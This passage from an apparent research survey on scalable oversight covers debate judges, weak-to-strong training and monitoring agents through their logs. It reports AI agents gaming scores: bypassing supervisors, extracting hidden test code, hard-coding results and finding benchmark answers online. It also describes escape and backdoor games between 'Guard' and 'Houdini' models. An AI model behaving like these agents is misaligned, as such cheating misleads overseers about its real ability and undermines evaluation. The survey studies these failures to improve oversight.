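| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Debate better | Debate worse |

On the remaining task, which included images, only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, and debate made no clear difference. Kenton and colleagues think GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative cases for scalable oversight. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the models it judged.

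The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 of them about logic puzzles. In 11 of those 12, the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. The judge had the evidence it needed but misused it, so these errors came from a capability gap rather than partial observation.

The school mathematics task looks closest to tool use, because the two answers were Python programs. The experimenters had run the programs to find out which was correct. But neither the debaters nor the judge could run them, so the debaters had no tool that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues list tool use and code execution as ideas for future experiments.

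*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests when debate helps with code. One model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker judge decided whether to accept the answer. Debate beat consultancy in three of the five model combinations, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, debate made no difference, and the judge checked claims much less often once a critic joined in.

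A critic that can see a tool's output should know more than a judge that can't, so the critic could be more useful when tool work is hidden from the judge. But the judge also has a harder time checking the critic's claims, because it can't see the evidence for them, and so may be less able to use the critic's help.

Longer debates don't seem to solve this. Kenton and colleagues found no significant benefit from three rounds over one, and Elasky and colleagues got most of the benefit from a single critique. But neither experiment gave the judge a hidden computation to uncover over several rounds, so more rounds might still help in that case.

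### When the model chooses its side

Consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, and a model in ordinary use would argue for the answer it prefers. Kenton and colleagues therefore also did a separate analysis of cases where the consultant, or one of the debaters, argued for the answer the model would have chosen itself. That answer was correct on 88% of the questions with a withheld text and 84% of the other text questions.

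Judges in consultancy were about as likely to believe a wrong answer as a right one. In debate, they rejected far more of the wrong answers but also a few more of the right ones. When judges lacked the text, they were more accurate overall in consultancy than in debate, because the model was usually right.

Suppose a model gives 88 right answers and 12 wrong ones. A judge who accepts every answer makes 88 correct decisions and catches no errors. A judge who accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones makes about 85 correct decisions and catches six errors. The second judge is slightly less accurate but more useful for training, because rejecting wrong answers discourages the model from producing them.

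None of these experiments trained the debaters, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did, with a weaker model as judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means getting high scores without doing the task well. Debate reduced reward hacking, but accuracy levelled off below what training on known correct answers achieved. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues still expect models trained through debate to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

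### A calculator for the debaters

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure of an oversight method. A judge who believes whatever a truthful model says will be accurate, but would also believe the model if it started lying. They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. Their agent score difference is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

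Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer when the model argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer when the model argues for it. They come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. If $p_{\text{true}}$ is 0.8 and $p_{\text{false}}$ is 0.6, the score is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6$, or about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1, so the score is 0 and honesty brings no advantage.

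The paper's main results use a version of the score that stays finite when a probability is zero. By the paper's formula, this version equals twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it is 0.4 in this example and at most 2.

The test used 100 school mathematics questions from GSM8K. The judge, GPT-4o mini, never had a calculator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku argued both with and without one, and DeepSeek-V3 argued only without one.

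| Help for the judge | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| None | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

When the judge gets no help, or when both debaters write at the same time, the two probabilities add up to 1. In those cases, the scores imply that the judge gave the correct answer an average probability of 81% without help and about 85% with debate.

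Consultancy did much worse than a single argument, although the main intended difference was that the judge could question the consultant. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The instructions may also have contributed. Consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct and that their only goal was to convince the judge. The models that wrote a single argument were told, like the debaters, to find a plausible reading of the question that would make their answer right.

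### Why this hardly tests hidden computation

The experiment mostly left out arithmetic mistakes, the kind a calculator prevents. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the wrong answers and told it to include conceptual errors, because models with calculators would be unlikely to add two numbers wrongly.

Here is an invented question of this kind: Maya read 12 pages on Monday, 4 more than on Sunday. How many pages did she read in total? The correct answer is 20, because she read 8 pages on Sunday. The wrong answer might reverse the comparison, giving 16 pages for Sunday and 28 in total. The sum is easy and a calculator would confirm it, so the judge has to read the question carefully to reject this answer.

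The judge could probably see the calculator's work as well, which would make it closer to a transcript than to a hidden computation. The debaters' instructions counted a tool call toward the 100 or so words in a typical argument, which suggests that the call appeared in the text the judge read.

The scores in the table also combine all five debating setups, only two of which had a calculator. One chart labels its results by model, but the paper doesn't compare either Claude model's scores with and without the calculator. The experiment therefore shows that debate helped a little on school mathematics, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens when a judge lacks a tool.

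### What happens when people judge

In every debate so far, models have judged in place of people. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who already knew a model's answer and had to decide whether it was right. In one experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants knew that it was right most of the time. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4.

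The group with the list was right 73% of the time, and the group without it 74%. Accepting every answer without any research would have scored 75%. Experts thought only about 40% of the lists' suggestions were likely to be useful, so better guidance might have helped. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%, but the two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment.

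After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and participants may have trusted its conclusion more each time they confirmed one. Someone checking the report about Priya could likewise confirm her name, her \$10,000 limit and the dates, and become more confident in a wrong total.

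Arguments for both sides may help with this. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, which got three of them right. Half first read GPT-3.5's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't clearly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong. This improvement comes from an exploratory analysis, although Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern with model judges when the debater chose its own side.

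Participants in this experiment averaged 71%, which was worse than GPT-3.5 alone. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people with a model's help had beaten the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that data and found that people did worse on the exam questions if they exchanged more than one message with the model. Those participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest, rather than by catching its mistakes. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

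### Can a weaker model stand in for a person?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) directly compared people and models as judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their human experiments included 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as early supersonic airliners. The judges chose between two statements before and after the debate. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about the general topic.

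People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate ($p = 0.028$) but barely changed after a consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply that 92 people judged the debates, with 38 right before and 53 right after. This is stronger evidence that people improved than that they ended up reliable, because with so few people, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The 9-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance.

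Combining several judges' answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The table shows how people and some of the models did before and after a debate, when the models had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
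| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The paper's title is too sweeping, since GPT-5.2 did correct its judgments. Anyone who had tested debate only on Gemma would have concluded that it harms judges, which was not true of people.

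The comparison is somewhat unfair because most of the models could already answer the questions correctly and had little room to improve. Carro and colleagues tried to correct for this by telling models to hold a true or false belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to around 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, but made little difference to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. When GPT-5.2 was told to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

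A model that keeps such a belief may only be following its instructions, which were to answer from the assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave it good reasons. A person who is mistaken about supersonic airliners has not been instructed to hold that belief.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to overturn something they already believe. That would fit the results of Kenton and colleagues, where debate helped most when the judge couldn't read the text. It also suggests that models may be better stand-ins for people in experiments on hidden tool work. Neither a model judge nor a human judge would have seen newly invented expense records before, so both would start with the same ignorance. They might still respond differently to a persuasive argument or a long log. Model judges are a cheap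 way to find promising methods, but developers who plan to rely on people need to test those methods on people too.

### An experiment that would test a missing tool

A better experiment than the one with the calculator would use questions that require a program to answer, such as which employees overspent according to 2,000 newly generated expense lines. The experimenters would compute the correct answers in advance and produce wrong ones by planting mistakes in the program or its data, for example by adding refunds instead of subtracting them or loading last quarter's file. Including a few conceptual mistakes, such as misreading the question, would show whether judges have more trouble with hidden errors than with visible ones.

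The same model would argue with and without a code interpreter, so that any difference came from the tool. Separately, the experimenters would vary what the judge gets, adding one thing at a time:

| What the judge gets | What an improvement over the previous row would suggest |
|---|---|
| The answer and the arguments | – |
| The transcript as well | The judge can find mistakes in the code |
| The execution record as well | The judge needed the data or the intermediate results |
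| A code interpreter as well | The judge had the evidence but couldn't process it by hand |

Each row needs both a weak judge and a judge as capable as the debaters, so that the experimenters can separate the effect of missing information from the effect of a capability gap.

The experimenters would run direct answering, consultancy and debate in each row, with debate run both with and without a program that checks quotations against the tool's log. Debate might work well on some mistakes without that check. If one debater points out that the faulty sieve counted 0 and 1 as primes, the judge needs only school mathematics to see that this would be an error and that it explains the difference of two. But if a debater says that Priya received a \$1,400 refund, the judge needs a verified quotation or the expense record itself.

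The results should report right and wrong answers separately, because a judge who rejects everything catches every error. The agent score difference would also measure whether agents score better by being honest. A hundred questions are too few, since an accuracy of 75% would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%, the experimenters would need about 300 questions per condition, or fewer if every condition used the same questions.

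People should judge at least some of the cases. Half of these people could read the expense record before they see the model's answer, and the other half could read it afterwards. Comparing the two groups would show whether knowing the answer makes people more likely to overlook the refund.

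## What do weak-to-strong studies show, and do they cover tool use?

Weak-to-strong studies measure how much a weak supervisor's mistakes hold back the stronger model it trains. In most of these studies, a small model, the supervisor, labels a set of questions, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels.

### Measuring what the student recovers

The formula for performance gap recovered (PGR) uses the supervisor's score, the student's score and the ceiling, which is the score the same student gets after training on correct labels.

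$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75. The remaining 5 points are the supervision gap, the performance lost because of the weak labels. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

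A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the OpenAI study that defined the measure, used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to label photographs for two stronger networks. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time.

| Student | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
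| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

ViT-B/8 became the more accurate of the two, but it has the lower PGR because it had further to go.

### OpenAI's original experiments

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Each supervisor was first trained on correct labels and then labelled new examples for the student.

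| Task | PGR with ordinary training | As the student got larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Above 0.2 even across very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose |
| Finding the best move in a chess puzzle | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 across some narrow gaps | PGR fell |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stayed low |

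The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, probably because a large model has already learned a lot about these tasks in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. On many of the language tasks, giving the largest models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as training them.

Results were worst on the preference task, which is the closest to how developers train chatbots because it produces the reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for models far more capable than people.

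"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also reports some simple improvements. On the language tasks, the student was rewarded for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the weak supervisor's labels. When the gap between supervisor and student was widest, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. In chess, using a series of models of intermediate size, each labelling puzzles for the next, improved results. On the preference task, PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2 when the student first trained on the text of the conversations without any preference labels. None of these methods worked well on all three kinds of task.

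### When the student copies its supervisor

A student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would repeat every mistake in them and have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues saw students move in that direction. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose, then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks and 0.05 on the preference task, but finding that peak requires the correct answers. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes.

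Larger students copied fewer of their weak supervisors' errors. This pattern may not hold for future models supervised by people. The students in the experiment had no particular practice at imitating small models, but a model trained on huge amounts of human writing should be good at predicting what a person would say, and could become what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator.

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's verdict to each question, as "I think this is correct" or "incorrect". This made the verdict trivial to copy, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, or from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence method.

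### Filtering out bad labels

One way to limit the copying is to remove wrong labels before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) does this with a filter, a small neural network that uses the weak model's internal activity at the end of its answer to estimate whether each label is right. The filter learns from questions with known answers, such as the exam questions in MMLU, and then scores the weak model's answers to other questions. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

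The table gives average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests for two pairs of models. For each pair, all the training sets were the same size.

| | OLMo 2, 1B supervising 13B | Qwen3, 0.6B supervising 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Student trained on filtered weak labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
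| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

With the filter, weak labels worked about as well as correct ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a "recovery" of 95.9% for the OLMo student, but they measure it from the student's score before training, so it isn't the same as PGR. The PGR would be 0.99, but the same student would have a PGR of 0.81 with no training, because it started so far ahead of its supervisor. PGR can therefore make weak supervision look useful when the student has learned almost nothing from it.

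In chess, the largest Qwen3 student solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on a weak model's filtered labels and 39.9% after training on the dataset's own answers. The filter favoured easier puzzles, which seemed to help smaller students but didn't explain the gain for larger ones. Some of the dataset's answers were also not the best moves, according to a chess engine. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filter's choice of puzzles but replaced the weak model's moves with the dataset's, the student still scored 43.6%, so most of the benefit came from choosing good examples. A chain of students, each labelling for the next, reached 48.2%. The OLMo models did less well, with the 13-billion-parameter student scoring 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with the dataset's answers.

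The filter needs correct answers to questions of a similar kind. It worked when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it from one multiple-choice test to another, but worked less well when they changed the type of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

### Criticism instead of labels

A weak supervisor may be able to give useful advice on a problem it can't solve. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* by Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker one criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The weak model might only suggest checking a boundary case or a missing condition.

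| Test | Strong model alone | After the weak model's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The gain on AIME is two problems out of 60. The comparison also gives the strong model a second attempt only when it gets criticism, so the second attempt alone might explain some of the improvement. This seems likely on IFEval, where Jin and colleagues deliberately reused bad criticism, choosing comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one when they could find them. With these comments, the model still scored 88.0%, compared with 77.8% without criticism, counting a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Good comments raised the score to 90.9%, so the quality of the criticism made some difference.

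Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer as they would after receiving criticism. On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%. They trained only on criticism that led to a correct revised answer, so the method still relied on knowing the correct answers.

Criticism might help with hidden tool work because the critic can suggest a useful check without seeing that work. Someone who knows accounting but hasn't seen Priya's expenses could ask whether the script handled refunds correctly, and the model could go back and look. Jin and colleagues gave neither model any tools, so they didn't test this.

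### Why more labels may not be enough

The student can also correct the labels itself. In label refinement, a strong model reads some weakly labelled examples, works out what they have in common, and writes new labels for training. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under their assumptions, both label refinement and training directly on weak labels leave some error however much data there is.

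They treat a model as having several ways of answering, which they call concepts. Preparing the model for a new task changes how often it uses each one. Let $q(k' \mid x)$ be the probability that concept $k'$ is the right one for question $x$, and $P(k \mid x, k')$ the probability that the model infers concept $k$ from the examples when $k'$ is right. The refined labels then use concept $k$ with probability

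$$\hat q(k \mid x) = \sum_{k'} q(k' \mid x)\, P(k \mid x, k')$$

Suppose the right approach is always to answer step by step, and the model recognises this from the weak examples 90% of the time. Then 10% of its new labels follow the wrong approach, and relabelling a million more questions in the same way leaves that share at 10%.

Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that would reach the right answers with enough data, but they say it may be impractical for real tasks. So their result applies to particular methods and doesn't rule out better ones. It is also consistent with the filter's success, because the filter uses extra information about which of the weak model's answers are right.

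### Chains of overseers

A weak model that can't oversee a much stronger one might be able to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They had models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", but didn't train any models.

As in chess, each player gets an Elo rating based on its results. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

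$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent would win one game in eleven. Because a model can be better at one role than the other, Engels and colleagues gave each model a separate rating for each role in each game. They then estimated how these ratings rose with general ability, measured by the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

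Every step in a chain has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds $0.8^3$, or about 51%, of the time. For each game, Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps and the resulting chance of success when the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
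| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help find and vote out a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story narrated by another model | 9.4% |

The debate result is hardly better than the others, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. All four numbers are also extrapolations, because nobody played a chain of games and the models in the study were at most 274 points apart in general ability. The Houdinis were following instructions to misbehave, and a model that had learned to evade oversight in training might behave differently.

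Some of the games hid information from the Guard. Villagers didn't know who the killer was, and in Wargames the narrator gave the monitor only its own view of events. In Backdoor Code, however, the Guard could read the whole program except the comments. More capable Houdinis produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect. The games differ in so many other ways that we can't tell from their results how much hidden information reduces a Guard's chances, and no Guard or Houdini used tools.

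### Nine agents try to raise the score

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents worked on the weak-to-strong problem. Two human researchers first spent seven days refining four existing methods. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base and the supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, both small open models. The researchers' best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had a workspace for running experiments, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that returned a PGR for each idea. After five days and about 800 agent-hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97. This cost around \$18,000, or \$22 per agent-hour.

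Some of that success carried over to new tasks. The best method, developed on chat data, reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea with a simple measure, so the method might still work at that scale with changes. Anthropic also warns that the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they are given.

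Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. One bypassed the weak supervisor to get the right answers in mathematics, and another ran the code to get the answers to a coding task. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

In one study of oversight, an automatic score graded work that agents did with tools. It measured only how well the student model performed, so a shortcut that produced right answers could score as high as a real improvement in weak supervision. To tell them apart, someone had to look at how the agents got their results. Anthropic recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers, and that developers use tests the agents can't tamper with.

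### Which studies cover tool use?

The work closest to training a tool-using student is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* by Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025). A weak agent makes many attempts in an interactive environment, some successful and some not. The researchers combine these attempts into a tree, where two attempts share a path until their actions differ. The strong model then learns from the points where one choice led to a better result than another. Ye and colleagues report that it can outperform a strong model trained on expert demonstrations.

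But the environment scores each attempt by how well the agent did the task. The weak agent only provides the examples, so there is no weak grader whose view could be incomplete.

| Study | Does the supervisor see less than the student? | Does the student have tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, main experiments | No, both get the same questions | No |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | No, both get the same questions | No |
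| Jin and colleagues | No, the critic gets the question and the answer | No |
| Somerstep and colleagues (theory) | No, both respond to the same question | No |
| Engels and colleagues | In some games, but there is no student to train | No |
| Ye and colleagues | The environment does the scoring | It acts in an environment |
| Anthropic, the two small models | No, both work on the same tasks | No |
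| Anthropic, the nine agents | The score covers results, not methods | Yes, but the agents are the researchers |

None of these studies trains a tool-using student on the verdicts of a weak grader who can't see the tools' work. In most of them, the supervisor labels the questions in advance and never looks at the student's work, so hiding tool work from it would make no difference. The preference task is more like grading, because the supervisor compares two finished responses, but the student reads the same text as the supervisor. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave some models a calculator in their experiment, but didn't train any of them.

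### Random mistakes and blind spots

Weak-to-strong studies are still useful here because they show that a student can recover from some kinds of grading mistakes much more easily than others. A grader who can't see part of the work tends to make the same mistake whenever that part matters.

Suppose a company has 1,000 expense reports written by a model. In 200 of them, the total is wrong because the model's script added a refund it should have subtracted. The other 800 are correct. Two graders label the reports, and a student model with access to the expense records learns from their labels which reports to approve.

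One grader has the records but is careless, and gives the wrong verdict on a random 20% of reports. The other is careful but sees only the totals, which all look plausible, and approves everything. Both are right 80% of the time. If the student learns the most common verdict for each kind of report, the results are very different:

| Grader | Approves, of 800 correct reports | Approves, of 200 reports with a refund error | Student's accuracy | PGR |
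|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, sees the records | 640 | 40 | 100% | 1 |
| Careful, sees only the totals | 800 | 200 | 80% | 0 |

The careless grader's mistakes average out, because most labels of each kind are right. The careful grader's labels consistently train the student to approve refund errors, and more labels would only reinforce this. In Lang and colleagues' theory, too, a model trained on a partial view learns what looks good to the grader.

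The result can be even worse when the grader sometimes sees the missing evidence. If the careful grader can check some of the records and catches 40% of the refund errors, 88% of the labels are right. But most reports with a refund error are still labeled "approve", so the student approves them all and scores only 80%, for a PGR of −0.67. If the grader catches 60% of the errors, the student learns to reject them and scores 100%. In this simple model, the student learns to reject a particular kind of error only if the grader catches it more than half the time.

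Burns and colleagues ran a similar comparison on science questions. They represented each question as a list of numbers taken from inside a language model. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used only the first part of the list, while the student used all of it. The student did little better than its supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor with a partial list, the student did about as well as that supervisor had done before the extra mistakes. This suggests that training removed the random mistakes but kept those caused by the missing numbers.

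This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a supervisor with a partial view. But the missing numbers were part of a model's internal description of a question, not a fact such as Priya's refund.

A capable student might be less likely to copy the grader's blind spot than the student in the example. It may already know that refunds should be subtracted, and in OpenAI's experiments larger students copied fewer mistakes. Rewarding confidence could reduce copying further. But a student that can easily predict what the grader will approve may copy the grader anyway, as happened when Burns and colleagues put the grader's verdict in the question.

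Filtering the labels seems less promising. It relies on signs in the weak model's internal activity that an answer is wrong. A grader model that sees only plausible totals has the same kind of evidence for right and wrong totals, so its internal activity may contain no such signs.

A developer could instead train only on cases the grader can check fully, and hope the student applies what it learns to the rest. Burns and colleagues tried something similar by training models on correct answers to easy examples. On language tasks, large models often did well on the full range of examples. But in chess, models trained only on easy puzzles did no better on hard ones than models with no such training.

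All of this assumes that the student can see the refunds. If the script discards them before the student reads its output, the student can't tell the two kinds of report apart. Even with perfect labels, the best it could do is approve everything and be right 80% of the time. The ceiling would then equal the score of the grader who sees only the totals. That would leave no gap for better training to recover, so PGR would be undefined.

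## What does a grader gain from reading the full record or having tools of its own?

A model trained on a grader's verdicts tends to inherit the grader's blind spots, so an obvious remedy is to show the grader more. Researchers can measure the effect by grading the same work twice, first from the result alone and then from the record of how it was produced.

### One set of runs, three scores

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates from the same runs.

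The answers differed because the model had sometimes cheated by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task didn't allow. In one task, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
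|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

A grader who saw only whether each submission passed would have counted the cheating as success. Counting it that way gives a time horizon at least 24 times as long as METR's usual rule does.

An invented example shows how the rule can matter this much. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at very long tasks. Three succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four succeed by cheating. The success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we leave those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the same ten attempts could put these tasks beyond the model's horizon, at it or within it.

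METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Excluding the cheating left it without data on several informative long tasks, and it has few of those. After enlarging its collection in January, METR (2026) estimated that only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

METR also couldn't determine from the record how to score the cheating it found. It could reclassify only the cheating it detected, so any it missed still counts as success in all three rows. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so the 11.3-hour figure depends partly on how the test was worded.

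### Audits of agent logs

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine public benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about \$40,000. To find what the scores did not show, they searched 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks with Docent, a program from Transluce that uses language models to find specified kinds of behaviour.

Some high scores came from shortcuts. On AssistantBench, where agents research questions on the web, Docent found eight cases in which an agent had come across the benchmark's answers online. On two scientific benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

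The transcripts also showed that in roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though the obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure. Identical scores could also hide very different behaviour, since web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. In flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong card.

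Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand. This check can show whether the flags were right, but not how many cases Docent missed, so the audit is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

Several of the same researchers later examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), they started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those on which more capable agents did worse than less capable ones. They gave model judges the instructions, the log, the agent's submission and the reference answer, but not the official verdict, and had them decide whether each submission should have passed. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

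They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the reference answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

Kirgis and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent would complete five times out of five. Across 13 models, the average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they removed the 25 faulty tasks. The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on those tasks, so removing any 25 tasks that nearly every agent failed would have had almost the same effect. The claim that the benchmark underrated the agents therefore depends on whether the manual check correctly separated faulty tasks from hard ones. Another team had independently reported many of the same faults, which makes the claim more credible.

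On 13 of the remaining tasks, the customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The overall scores don't show this difference, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

### The same monitor with different views

An audit replaces an automatic test with people and models reading logs, so it changes both the grader and what the grader sees. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison that changes only what the grader sees. The grader here is a monitor, a model that reads another model's work to look for misbehaviour.

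| Monitor | What it sees besides the task's inputs |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | The model's written reasoning |
| Actions only | Tool calls, tool outputs and final answers |
| Full context | Reasoning, tool calls and outputs |

OpenAI used a set of tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. In some, the experimenters add something, such as a hint, to the task, and the monitor has to tell whether the addition changed the model's answer. In others, the problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took. In a third group, the monitor has to predict a property of the work, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

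The score is the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is the same as their product:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of real cases detected} \times \text{share of innocent cases cleared}$$

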